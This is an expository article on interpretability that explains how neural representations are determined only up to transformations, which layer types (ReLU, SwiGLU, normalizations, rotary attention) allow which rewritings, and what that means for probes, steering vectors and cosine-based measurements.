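# What can be interpreted when a neural representation is determined only up to a transformation

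## Why a representation is not unique, and the four kinds of ambiguity

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The numbers computed between input and output are the network's activations. For one input, the activations at one place in the network, called the reading point, form a vector h with d entries, and each of the d positions is a neuron. A representation is the map from inputs to activation vectors at the reading point. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses the word a little more narrowly, for the table of activations that a fixed set of inputs produces, which is what a researcher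 has in practice.

Interpretability researchers use a handful of tools to work out what these vectors stand for. A direction is a vector along which activations move when some property of the input changes, such as a sentence's tense. A linear probe is a list of weights w, one per neuron, fitted so that the weighted sum w·h (often plus a bias) predicts whether the property holds. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) fitted such probes for voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter on two small language models. In ablation, researchers delete part of an activation, by setting one neuron to zero or subtracting the component along a direction, and measure the effect on the output. In steering, they add a vector to the activation to push the output towards some behavior. Arditi and colleagues did both in a study of refusal in language models. They took the difference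 between a model's mean activations on two sets of prompts, added that vector to steer the model, and separately ablated its direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) examines this case closely.

All of these tools treat the activation as a list of d numbers, but many different lists are compatible with the same input-output behavior.

### Rewriting a network without changing its outputs

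Suppose a hidden layer with d-dimensional activations h is followed by a linear readout W, so that the output is y = Wh. For any invertible d×d matrix A, replacing h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because (WA⁻¹)(Ah) = W(A⁻¹A)h = Wh. As Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, this still holds if a nonlinear function follows the readout, because that function receives the same values as before. Here, a "rewriting" means a change of weights that alters internal activations but no output.

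The network also has to produce Ah. If the hidden layer is linear, h = Vx + b, it can do so by replacing V with AV and b with Ab. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) works through this case. If a nonlinear function comes just before the point where h is read, changing the incoming weights generally won't produce Ah, and someone would have to add A to the architecture as an extra matrix. Which matrices can be used to rewrite a network without changing its architecture therefore depends on the layer.

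Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, carried out the insertion on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Every prediction stayed the same, and the largest change in any output score was about 0.000015, which is rounding error. The cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also listed each input's ten nearest neighbors before and after. The number of neighbors on both lists, divided by the number on either list, was 0.72. Cain describes this as roughly 28 percent of neighbors changing, but an overlap of 0.72 corresponds to only one or two of the ten dropping out. These results come from a single layer of a small model.

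A two-neuron example shows the same thing. The activation is h = (2,3), and two features have the directions u = (1,0) and v = (0,1), so h = 2u + 3v. The readout W = (1,1) adds the two neurons and gives an output of 5. Applying the matrix A = [[1,1],[0,1]] changes the activation to Ah = (5,3). The readout becomes WA⁻¹ = (1,0), and the output is still 5.

In the rewritten network, the second neuron appears idle because its outgoing weight is zero, so setting its activation to zero leaves the output at 5. In the original network, the same ablation reduces the output from 5 to 2. The feature directions also change. Although u stays at (1,0), v becomes (1,1), so the two features, originally perpendicular, are now 45 degrees apart. The coefficients do not change, since (5,3) is two of the new u plus three of the new v.

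### Displacements and linear functionals

A steering vector and a probe's weights are both stored as arrays of d numbers, but the transformation A changes them in different ways. Yao and colleagues base much of their argument on this difference.

A displacement, such as a steering vector, is the difference between two activations. If every activation h becomes Ah, a displacement v becomes Av. A linear functional maps an activation h to a number, such as w·h. To get the same number after the change, we need new weights w′ such that w′·(Ah) = w·h for every h. The only solution is w′ = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A.

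In the running example, let w = (1,0) be the functional that gives the amount of the first feature. On h = (2,3) it gives 2. The rewriting changes h to (5,3) and w to (1,−1), so the result is still 5 − 3 = 2. The direction u of the same feature was also (1,0), but it stays (1,0). The two arrays transform differently because u is a displacement and w is a functional. A researcher who left the probe weights at (1,0) would now read 5, the sum of both features.

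When A is a rotation, A⁻ᵀ equals A and the two laws coincide, which is probably why the confusion often goes unnoticed. For a general A the laws differ, and Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning functionals into displacements that works in all coordinates assigns zero to everything. In two dimensions, every matrix with rows (1,0) and (a,b), with b nonzero, leaves the functional w = (1,0) unchanged. A rule that works in all coordinates must therefore assign to w a displacement (p,q) that all these matrices also leave unchanged. But they send (p,q) to (p, ap + bq), which equals (p,q) for all a and all nonzero b only if p and q are both zero.

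Using probe weights as a steering vector requires choosing an inner product, which determines how lengths and angles are measured. People usually make this choice by accepting the coordinates in which the activations came.

### Four classes of transformation

How much a rewriting can undermine a claim depends on the class of transformation A belongs to. Four classes matter most below.

| Class | What it does | What it preserves | What it can change | (2,3) under one example |
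|---|---|---|---|---|
| General linear | multiplies h by any invertible matrix | straight lines, subspaces, parallelism | angles, lengths, individual axes | the matrix A above: (5,3) |
| Orthogonal | rotates or reflects | all of those, plus angles and lengths | individual axes | a quarter turn: (−3,2) |
| Permutation with scaling | reorders the coordinates and multiplies each by its own nonzero number | lines, subspaces and parallelism, plus the set of axes and the ratio between two values of one neuron | angles, lengths, the order, sign and units of the neurons | double the first, then swap: (3,4) |
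| Elementwise | applies a separate invertible function to each coordinate, usually with a reordering | the set of axes and, if the functions are continuous, the ordering of values along each, up to reversal | straight lines, angles, ratios, distances | cube the first: (8,3) |

A constant shift may accompany any of them, since the next layer's bias can absorb it. It moves the origin and leaves displacements alone.

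Orthogonal maps and permutations with scaling are both special cases of general linear maps, but neither contains the other, so these classes cannot all be ordered from strict to loose. Doubling the first coordinate is a scaling but is not orthogonal, because it turns the perpendicular vectors (1,1) and (1,−1) into (2,1) and (2,−1), whose angle has a cosine of 0.6. A rotation by 45 degrees is orthogonal but mixes the two neurons, which reordering and rescaling cannot do. The maps that belong to both classes are the signed permutations, which only reorder neurons and flip signs. This is because a permutation with scaling has one nonzero entry in each column of its matrix, and an orthogonal matrix has columns of length one, so each nonzero entry must be 1 or −1.

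Elementwise transformations need not be linear. For example, cubing the first coordinate sends (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2), which lie on a line, to (0,0), (1,1) and (8,2), which do not. A transformation that is both elementwise and linear can only rescale and reorder coordinates, so the overlap between the two classes is permutation with scaling.

Combining the orthogonal class with the scaling class gives the whole general linear class, so a researcher who accepts both ambiguities must accept every invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues make this point about similarity measures: one that ignores rotations, reflections and separate rescalings of the neurons must ignore all invertible linear maps. This follows from the singular value decomposition, which expresses any matrix as a rotation or reflection, followed by a rescaling of the axes, followed by another rotation or reflection. The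 matrix A of the running example is a rotation, then a stretch by about 1.62 along one axis and a shrinkage to about 0.62 along the other, then a second rotation.

*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) compares the effects of rotating and rescaling a representation. It follows ten training runs of a network with 32 hidden neurons and measures how winding a path the representation takes as it learns, by dividing the length of the path by the distance between its ends. Reordering or rotating the hidden neurons, with output weights adjusted to compensate, left this ratio at 2.708. Rescaling each neuron by a factor between 0.5 and 2, again with exact compensation, raised it by 2.4 percent, to 2.772. The change in the ratio understates the effect of rescaling, because the path length fell by about 5 percent and the end-to-end distance by about 7 percent, and these changes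 partly cancel.

The names of the classes vary between authors, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. Mueller and colleagues, for example, list a definition of recovery "up to elementwise nonlinearities" that permits a further matrix multiplication after the elementwise functions. That matrix mixes the coordinates again, so the definition guarantees nothing about individual axes.

### Three sources of ambiguity

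A representation can fail to be unique for three separate reasons, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Rewriting one network is the most clear-cut of the four kinds of ambiguity. The original and rewritten networks give exactly the same outputs on every input, and one can find the available rewritings from the architecture alone. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this strict case from weight changes that preserve only the training loss, or only the outputs on a given batch of data. For instance, if the loss depends only on inner products between outputs, rotating all the outputs leaves the loss unchanged, but this is not a rewriting because the network then computes a different function.

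Some rewritings fall outside the four classes, which all keep the number of neurons fixed. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and more neurons than the function requires. Without changing the function, one can add neurons whose contributions cancel or never reach the output, duplicate existing neurons and split their outgoing weights, or rescale neurons. The paper compares representations by tabulating the inner product of the activation vectors for every pair of inputs. Two networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated tables.

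By contrast, a second model trained on the same data may not compute the same function as the first. The same study illustrates this with XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two binary inputs is on. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, reached six distinct two-neuron solutions from random starting weights. These fall into two families that solve the task with different functions, and the tables of inner products from opposite families are again nearly uncorrelated. Rotations and reflections preserve inner products, so no orthogonal map can turn a representation from one family into one from the other.

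Identifiability theorems concern whether anything tighter holds for a given type of model. A representation is identifiable up to a class of transformations if any two models that fit the same distribution have representations related by a member of that class. For example, a theorem might show that the two representations can differ only by an invertible matrix.

The third source of ambiguity is that a training run returns only one of the weight settings that would do equally well. The selection is partly systematic. Kornblith and colleagues recall that gradient descent, in the linear case, learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. They also show two image classifiers, trained from different random starting weights, whose hidden activations have similar leading principal components (the directions of greatest variance). But if the starting weights favor no direction,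 the orientation of the activations is an accident of the run, because training after a fixed rotation of the activations follows the same distribution of trajectories as training without it.

Other constraints also narrow the choice of representation. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with the same representation. When these networks must withstand random noise in their weights, their representations have much less freedom and have to reflect the task. Theiss and colleagues show that for nonlinear networks, under certain conditions, choosing the solution with the smallest weights makes the geometry unique, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the function. Neither result justifies assuming that an ordinary trained model has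 reached such a solution, but both give a reason why geometry sometimes recurs when the function doesn't require it.

### The rule for claims about a function

A claim about the function a model computes must keep its truth value under every rewriting of that model. If a claim is true of one set of weights and false of another that computes the same function, it cannot be about the function. In the running example, "the second neuron does not affect the output" and "the two features are perpendicular" both fail this test, while "the first feature is present in the amount 2" passes as long as the functional that reads the amount changes along with the activations.

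Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, uses the rule to test whether a measurement is valid, and applies the test to a common way of deciding how many principal components of the activations are more than noise. The procedure shuffles each neuron's values independently across tokens (the words or word pieces of a text) and keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds that of the shuffled data. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons have variances 4 and 1. Shuffling leaves these variances unchanged, so the largest component, with variance 4, does not exceed its shuffled counterpart and is not counted. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the largest component's variance at 4 but gives each neuron a variance of 2.5. The largest variance in the shuffled data is then 2.5, sampling noise aside, so the component is counted. The rotation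 has raised the count from zero to one without changing the shape of the cloud of activations.

Karasan rewrote five language models by such orthogonal changes of their hidden coordinates. In the version of the analysis that isolates this mechanism, the number of components changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases. In the full pipeline, that number feeds into a decision about whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question, and rewriting the models flipped that decision at a median rate of 0.26. Rerunning the analysis with new random seeds for the shuffling flipped none of 1,200 decisions, so repeating the analysis with another seed, the check most researchers would think of first, does not detect the problem.

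The rule also applies to quantities computed from gradients. If a model contains a product of weight matrices BA, multiplying B by a number c and dividing A by c leaves the product unchanged, but it multiplies the gradient for A by c and divides the gradient for B by c. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that if two or more components can be rescaled independently in this way, their raw gradient magnitudes can be put in any order by choosing the scales. A ranking of components by raw gradient size therefore fails the test as evidence of which ones matter to the function.

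A claim that passes the test is either true or false of the function, and evidence can then settle which.

### The objection from the single trained network

Training produces one particular set of weights, and the angle between two directions in that network is a measurable fact even if other weights could have done the same job. Yao and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal and accept it. They reply that a property that changes when the network is rewritten in an equivalent form belongs to these weights and the procedure that produced them, not to the function. Before attributing the property to anything more general than a single run, researchers must show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs, and Yao and colleagues think that they rarely supply this evidence.

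How much this reply weakens a finding depends on what the finding is for. An engineer who fits a probe to monitor one deployed model needs only a fact about that model's weights, provided the weights don't change. Compression can change them. Karasan notes that the compression methods QuaRot and SpinQuant work by inserting rotations into language models and absorbing them into the adjacent weights. A probe fitted before such a step needs the same rotation to keep working.

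The claim that language models keep two concepts perpendicular is about what training tends to produce, and a single model is only one data point for it. Agreement across many training runs would support the claim, but it would still not be a claim about the function a model computes, because rewriting the representation could remove the right angle without changing any output. Kornblith and colleagues found principal components that recur across runs, which suggests that training reliably produces some of the same geometry, at least in image classifiers and along the directions of largest variance. Their result doesn't show whether the directions of smaller variance, where a particular concept may well lie, also recur.

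## Finding which rewritings a given layer allows

To test a claim against every rewriting of a model, a researcher needs to know which rewritings are possible at the place where the claim applies. These can differ even within a single layer. The values entering a nonlinear function may allow one set of rewritings, the values leaving it another, and the sum to which the layer adds its result a third.

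The procedure has three steps:

1. Name the reading point. "Layer 12" is too vague, because a layer contains several.
2. List every operation that writes to that point and every operation that reads from it.
3. Find the matrices A for which a change of weights makes the writers produce Ah instead of h and lets the readers undo the change.

Weight matrices do not restrict A in the third step because they can absorb A or its inverse, as in the linear layer described earlier. The restrictions come from operations with no weights to adjust, such as a nonlinear function, a normalization or the addition of two vectors. If one of these operations is between the reading point and the nearest weight matrix, applying A before the operation must have the same effect as applying some matrix B after it. When B equals A, A commutes with the operation.

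According to Yao and colleagues, a claim about the function must hold under every map in the resulting set, and a researcher may require it to hold under additional maps.

### Passing a matrix through a nonlinear function

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible linear changes to the input of common nonlinear functions are equivalent to invertible linear changes to the output. Let σ be a function that acts on each coordinate separately. Its intertwiner group consists of the invertible matrices A for which some invertible B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every vector x. Multiplying the layer's incoming weights and bias by A and its outgoing weights by B⁻¹ leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Activations before σ are multiplied by A, and activations after it are multiplied by B.

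The most common choice of σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For ReLU, A determines B. Since ReLU leaves (1,0) unchanged, the first column of B must be ReLU(A(1,0)), and the second column must likewise be ReLU(A(0,1)). We can then test A on any other input.

ReLU does not allow a rotation by 45 degrees, which sends (x,y) to ((x−y)/√2, (x+y)/√2). It would be allowed only if there were a matrix B such that rotating and then applying ReLU always gave the same result as applying ReLU and then B. The rotation sends (1,0) to (0.71, 0.71), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and (0,1) to (−0.71, 0.71), which ReLU turns into (0, 0.71). Since ReLU leaves (1,0) and (0,1) themselves unchanged, these two results are the only possible columns of B. But for the input (2,3), rotating gives (−0.71, 3.54), which ReLU turns into (0, 3.54), while applying ReLU and then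 B gives (1.41, 3.54).

The matrix A = [[1,1],[0,1]] of the running example fails too, but the failure is harder to see. The two columns give B = A, and on (2,3) both sides equal (5,3). On (−1,2), however, applying A and then ReLU gives (1,2), while applying ReLU and then A gives (2,2). The equation has to hold for every vector, so agreement on a few inputs can mislead. Zhao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a two-layer network's hidden activations are never all zero. On one chosen input, a suitable change of readout can then compensate for any invertible matrix.

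Godfrey and colleagues prove the general result by differentiating σ(Ax) = Bσ(x). For row i and column j this gives

σ′(aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ) · aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ · σ′(xⱼ).

If row i of A had two nonzero entries, in columns j and k, we could vary xₖ while holding the other coordinates fixed. The right side would stay constant, but the left side would change, because the slope of a nonlinear function is not the same everywhere. Each row of A can therefore have only one nonzero entry. Since A is invertible, these entries lie in different columns, so A must be a permutation with scaling. The proof assumes that σ has a slope everywhere except at finitely many points, which is true of all the functions in common use.

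We still need to find which scale factors a satisfy σ(ax) = bσ(x) for some b and all x. For ReLU, every positive a works, with b = a. A negative a fails at x = −1, where the left side is positive and the right side is zero. ReLU therefore allows only permutations with positive scaling. For example, doubling the first coordinate and then swapping the two sends (−1,2) to (2,−2), which ReLU turns into (2,0). Applying ReLU first gives (0,2), which the same map also sends to (2,0).

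The next table gives the results for other functions. The entry for tanh comes from Zhao and colleagues and the rest from Godfrey and colleagues.

| Function | Allowed before it (A) | Resulting change after it (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (a linear layer) | any invertible matrix | the same matrix |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | permutation with positive scaling | the same matrix |
| Sigmoid | permutation | the same matrix |
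| Tanh | permutation with sign flips | the same matrix |
| GELU | permutation | the same matrix |
| Polynomial xᵈ, with d at least 2 | permutation with nonzero scaling | the same reordering, with each factor raised to the power d |
| Gaussian bump | permutation with sign flips | the same reordering, without the flips |

The polynomial row shows why it matters whether a neuron's value is read before or after σ. If σ squares its input, tripling the value before σ multiplies the value after σ by nine, and flipping the sign before σ has no effect after it.

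The sigmoid and GELU entries need qualification. The definition requires B to be a matrix, so it excludes constant shifts, which the next layer's bias could absorb. If shifts are allowed, the sigmoid also permits sign flips, because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, does not permit rescaling, but the discrepancy is modest. Doubling an input of 1 before applying GELU gives 1.95, while doubling the output instead gives 1.68. GELU nearly equals ReLU far from zero, so rescaling a GELU neuron changes the outputs noticeably only for inputs near zero.

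For ReLU, the allowed maps also distinguish the coordinate axes from other directions. Godfrey and colleagues prove that if a finite set of rays starting at the origin stays the same set under every allowed map, each of its rays lies along a coordinate axis. They suggest this may be one reason single units in ReLU networks are easier to interpret than mixtures of units.

A nonlinear function singles out the coordinate axes only when it acts on one coordinate at a time. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) studies functions that change a vector's length but keep its direction, for example by replacing the length r with tanh(r). Rotating a vector does not change its length, so rotations commute with all such functions.

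Bird uses this freedom to simplify a network. The singular value decomposition factors the weight matrix of a middle layer into an orthogonal map, a rescaling of the axes, and a second orthogonal map. The layers on either side can absorb the orthogonal maps, which leaves a middle layer in which each neuron connects to just one neuron of the next. The outputs don't change, so the function that a network of this type computes doesn't determine which neurons are connected.

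### A test on image classifiers

Godfrey and colleagues tested the ReLU result on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In these networks, a channel (one feature computed at every position in the image) corresponds to a neuron. The networks had five layers and no skip connections, and the researchers left out batch normalization for this experiment to stay close to the theory. Accuracy was about 87 percent after 50 epochs (passes through the training data).

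They then chose a layer and multiplied its weights and biases by a matrix that acted on the channels just before ReLU. The matrix was either a random permutation with positive scaling factors drawn from a lognormal distribution, or a random orthogonal matrix. They froze that layer and everything before it, trained the later layers for another 50 epochs, and recorded how much validation accuracy had fallen, which they call the rotation penalty. They ran ten trials with different random seeds.

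The penalty was significantly smaller for permutations with scaling than for orthogonal matrices, as the theory predicts. After a permutation with scaling, the next layer can recover the original function exactly by learning to apply B⁻¹, whereas after the orthogonal transformations used here, no change to that layer's weights can do so for all inputs.

The experiment measures how well the later layers relearn, which is a looser test than checking whether the network still computes the same function. Retraining can use the information that rotated features still carry, and uneven scale factors may slow it even when an exact solution exists. A more direct check would multiply the next layer by B⁻¹ and compare the outputs without any training. The same rotation placed after ReLU would do no harm because the next weight matrix could absorb it, which is why the predictions of Cain's digit classifier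 did not change.

### Gated units: a derivation

Many recent language models use gated units instead of ReLU or GELU neurons. In SwiGLU, each hidden unit computes two numbers from the input, a gate g and a linear value u, and outputs SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) is g times the sigmoid of g. The results above cover activation functions that take a single number, so gated units need their own derivation.

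Suppose a matrix A acts on the gates, C on the linear values and B on the products. For output i, the requirement is

SiLU(aᵢ₁g₁ + … + aᵢₙgₙ) · (cᵢ₁u₁ + … + cᵢₙuₙ) = bᵢ₁SiLU(g₁)u₁ + … + bᵢₙSiLU(gₙ)uₙ.

This has to hold for all values of the g's and u's, so the factors multiplying each uₖ must match:

cᵢₖ · SiLU(aᵢ₁g₁ + … + aᵢₙgₙ) = bᵢₖ · SiLU(gₖ).

C is invertible, so its row i has some nonzero entry cᵢₖ. For that k, the right side depends only on gₖ, so the left side must too, and aᵢₖ is therefore the only nonzero entry in row i of A. Row i of C cannot have a second nonzero entry, because the same argument would then make the left side depend only on a different gate. All three matrices therefore reorder the units in the same way, and only the scale factors remain to be found.

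The linear value can be multiplied by any nonzero factor, because dividing the outgoing weight by the same factor cancels the change. This doesn't work for the gate, because the effect of rescaling it depends on its value. Doubling a gate value of 2 multiplies SiLU by 2.23, while doubling a gate value of −2 multiplies it by 0.30, so no single factor on the outgoing weight compensates for both. More generally, SiLU(ag)/SiLU(g) equals a times the ratio of sigmoids σ(ag)/σ(g). This ratio of sigmoids approaches 1 as g approaches zero, so it can be constant only if it is 1 everywhere, which requires a = 1.

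In a SwiGLU layer, we can permute the hidden products and multiply each by any nonzero number, including a negative one. If a unit fires negatively for French text, flipping the signs of its linear value and outgoing weights makes it fire positively without changing the layer's function, so the sign of its firing is not a property of the function. The gate's sign and size cannot be changed freely in this way.

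### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, networks with one hidden layer, process each token separately. Each block usually reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output back to the stream through a skip connection. At the end, a readout matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

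The writers are the token embedding and the last weight matrix of each block, and the readers are the normalization steps. RMSNorm, a widely used normalization step, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Researchers can fold the gains into the next weight matrices, which leaves only the division by the root mean square, a quantity proportional to the vector's length.

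If the stream changes from x to Ax, the normalization divides by the length of Ax instead of the length of x. A fixed matrix downstream can compensate only if A multiplies every vector's length by the same factor. The A of the running example does not meet this condition, because it leaves (1,0) at length 1 but stretches (0,1) to length 1.41. Orthogonal maps meet it, and so does multiplying the whole stream by one positive number, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The architecture therefore gives no axis of this stream a special role, although the Adam optimizer may.

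Skip connections add a further condition. The stream at any layer is the sum of everything written so far, so a rewriting must apply the same matrix to each term in that sum. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) derives this for transformers with LayerNorm, where one rotation, chosen at the first layer, must apply at every layer. Yao and colleagues object to reusing a direction found at one layer in another merely because both vectors have the same number of entries. In an ordinary transformer with RMSNorm, however, the same orthogonal map acts on both layers, so no rewriting of this kind changes the cosine between the two directions, though this doesn't settle whether the direction means the same thing in both layers.

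LayerNorm rules out most rotations because it subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing by their standard deviation. For example, it turns (2,3) into (−1,1) and (3,2) into (1,−1). After a quarter turn, the two inputs become (−3,2) and (−2,3), and LayerNorm turns both into (−1,1), so nothing downstream can recover the difference between them. Van Nierop finds that LayerNorm allows only the rotations that leave the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1) in place.

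He does not claim that this list is complete, and it omits a kind of rewriting that LayerNorm allows. Because LayerNorm discards the mean, a rewriting can change the mean in any way that keeps the whole map invertible. In two dimensions, for example, adding the first coordinate to both coordinates sends (2,3) to (4,5), and LayerNorm still returns (−1,1). The same map sends the perpendicular directions (1,0) and (0,1) to (2,1) and (0,1), whose cosine is 0.45. In a model with LayerNorm, rewriting therefore preserves angles in the stream only if the researcher first subtracts each vector's mean.

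Removing the mean from everything written to the residual stream and replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm recovers the full set of rotations. This leaves the outputs unchanged, but it changes the architecture as well as the weights.

Some models also normalize each block's output, with separate gains, before adding it to the residual stream. The last step before the addition then multiplies each coordinate by its gain, and no weight matrix follows that could absorb a rotation. If the gains all differ in size, the only rewritings allowed are reordering the coordinates, flipping their signs and scaling them all by a common factor. The residual stream therefore has preferred axes in some transformers but not in others, and one can tell which by listing the components that write to it.

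### Queries and keys

An attention block contains several heads, each with its own weights. A head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for each token it can attend to. It then scales the dot products q·k and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive attention weights that add up to one.

Attention uses queries and keys only through their dot products. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by Λ⁻ᵀ leaves all of those products unchanged. For example, the query (2,3) has dot products of 2 and 3 with the keys (1,0) and (0,1). With the running example's A as Λ, the query becomes (5,3) and the keys become (1,−1) and (0,1). The dot products are still 2 and 3, but the cosine between the keys changes from 0 to −0.71.

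In models without rotary position encoding (described next), adding the same vector c to every key also leaves the attention weights unchanged. The shift adds q·c to every score for a given query, and Zhao and colleagues note that adding a constant to all the inputs of softmax does not change its output. For example, adding (10,10) to the keys (1,0) and (0,1) raises their cosine from 0 to 0.995 without affecting the model's output.

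Rotary position encoding restricts which matrices can rewrite the queries and keys. It groups their coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different rate for each pair. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on how far apart the two tokens are. An allowed matrix must commute with these rotations at every distance. Yao and colleagues show that when the rates all differ, the only such matrices rotate each pair within its own plane and scale it by its own positive factor. For a head with 128 dimensions, this cuts the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128. Pairs that share a rate can also mix.

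Van Nierop estimates how many parameters of well-known models are redundant by counting one general linear map per head for queries and keys, another for values, and the shared rotation of the stream. This gives about 1.5 million redundant parameters for GPT-2, or 1.3 percent, and about 201 million for the largest LLaMA model. But LLaMA uses rotary encoding, which allows fewer query-key maps. Correcting the query-key term lowers the largest model's total to about 118 million.

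### Cosine similarity between keys

A layer with rotary encoding still allows rewritings that change cosine similarities. Yao and colleagues illustrate this using KeyDiff, a method for saving memory when a language model processes long texts. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and KeyDiff uses the cosine similarity between keys in the same head to decide which tokens to discard.

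Consider a head with four dimensions, which form two rotary planes, and three keys:

- k₁ = (1,0,1,0)
- k₂ = (1,0,0,1)
- k₃ = (0,1,1,0)

The key k₁ has a cosine of 0.5 with both k₂ and k₃. Multiplying the first plane of every key by 3 and dividing the first plane of every query by 3 leaves every attention score unchanged at every distance. But the cosine between k₁ and k₂ rises to 0.9, and the cosine between k₁ and k₃ falls to 0.1. Dividing the keys and multiplying the queries instead swaps these two values. A rule that drops the key most similar to k₁ would therefore discard k₂ in the first version of the model and k₃ in the second, although both versions compute the same function.

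Yao and colleagues object to the explanation of why KeyDiff works, which relies on cosines, lengths and principal components of keys, all of which a rewriting can change. They do not dispute that KeyDiff works well on the models its developers tested.

They also propose a replacement, which compares two keys by averaging (q·k₁ − q·k₂)² over actual queries. This is the mean squared change in attention score when one key is substituted for the other. It uses only dot products between queries and keys, so every rewriting leaves it unchanged. If the queries spread equally in all directions, it equals ordinary squared distance times a constant, and for keys of equal length it then ranks pairs as cosine does.

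Some models apply RMSNorm to each query and key before the rotary step. If the normalization has separate gains for queries and keys, the cosine is still not uniquely determined, because multiplying a plane's key gains by 3 and dividing its query gains by 3 can change the cosine without changing the attention scores.

### Values, hidden units and the readout

Each head also computes a value vector for every token, averages these vectors using the attention weights, and writes the result to the stream through an output matrix. Averaging commutes with every linear map, and rotary encoding is not applied to the values. A head's values can therefore be multiplied by any invertible matrix, independently of its queries and keys, if the output matrix absorbs the inverse. As a result, a single coordinate of a value vector has no meaning of its own in the function. Heads can be reordered along with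 their weights, but their values cannot be mixed across heads, because each head averages with different attention weights.

In many models, several query heads share one set of keys and values. All the query heads in such a group must use the same Λ, and their output matrices must undo the same change to the values.

The nonlinear function in an MLP block determines which rewritings its hidden units allow. The units can always be reordered, and ReLU and SwiGLU also allow rescaling. Van Nierop writes that the nonlinearity allows only the identity matrix, which is too strict.

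No weight matrix comes after the logits to undo a change, so they allow no rewriting if we treat them as the model's output. If only the probabilities matter, we can add the same number to all the logits, because this doesn't change the output of the softmax.

### When a particular network allows more

The procedure finds maps that work for every setting of the weights, but a given trained network may have further rewritings. In a ReLU network, for example, a neuron whose input is never positive always outputs zero, so its incoming weights can change in many ways without affecting the network's output. Zhao and colleagues review results on when the known rewritings are the only ones. Under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function differ only by permutations and sign flips. Some ReLU architectures have a sizable set of weights with no rewritings beyond permutation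 and positive scaling. In experiments, such weights became more common as networks grew wider and less common as they grew deeper.

A claim that survives every map in the table below may therefore still fail under a rewriting peculiar to the network at hand.

| Reading point | Allowed maps | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | one orthogonal map for all layers, times one positive number | division by length; skip connections |
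| Residual stream, LayerNorm | rotations and reflections of the mean-free part, shared by all layers, times one positive number; any change to the mean that keeps the map invertible | mean subtraction, division by standard deviation; skip connections |
| Residual stream, block outputs also normalized with unequal gains (RMSNorm) | one permutation with sign flips for all layers, times one positive number | gains applied just before the addition |
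| Queries and keys, no rotary encoding | any invertible matrix on queries, with its inverse transpose on keys; a common shift of the keys | the dot product |
| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | a separate rotation and positive scaling of each plane, with the opposite scaling on the other side | rotation rates that differ between planes |
| Values within a head | any invertible matrix | separate attention weights for each head |
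| MLP hidden units, ReLU | permutation with positive scaling | ReLU |
| MLP hidden units, GELU | permutation | GELU |
| MLP hidden units, SwiGLU products | permutation with nonzero scaling | the gate |
| SwiGLU gates before SiLU | permutation, shared with the products | SiLU |
| Logits | none, or a common shift if only probabilities count | no later weights |

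## Judging a linear probe: what survives an arbitrary linear map

The maps in the table above rewrite a single network, but a researcher who fits a linear probe usually wants the result to hold for any model that behaves the same way, including one trained from different starting weights. A theorem shows that if two language models or two classifiers give the same probabilities, then under a mild condition a single invertible matrix turns one model's final-layer representation into the other's.

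### From equal probabilities to a linear map

Let f(x) be the final representation of input x, meaning the vector that the last weight matrix multiplies, and let g(y) be the row of that matrix for output y, called its readout vector. The logit of y is f(x)·g(y), and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(z)), where the sum runs over all outputs z.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the theorem for models of this form, which include GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers. Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′ of the same dimension d, gives the same probabilities as the first.

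1. Choose two outputs a and b. Both models give the same ratio p(a|x)/p(b|x).
2. The denominators cancel in this ratio, so its logarithm is a difference of logits. Therefore (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).
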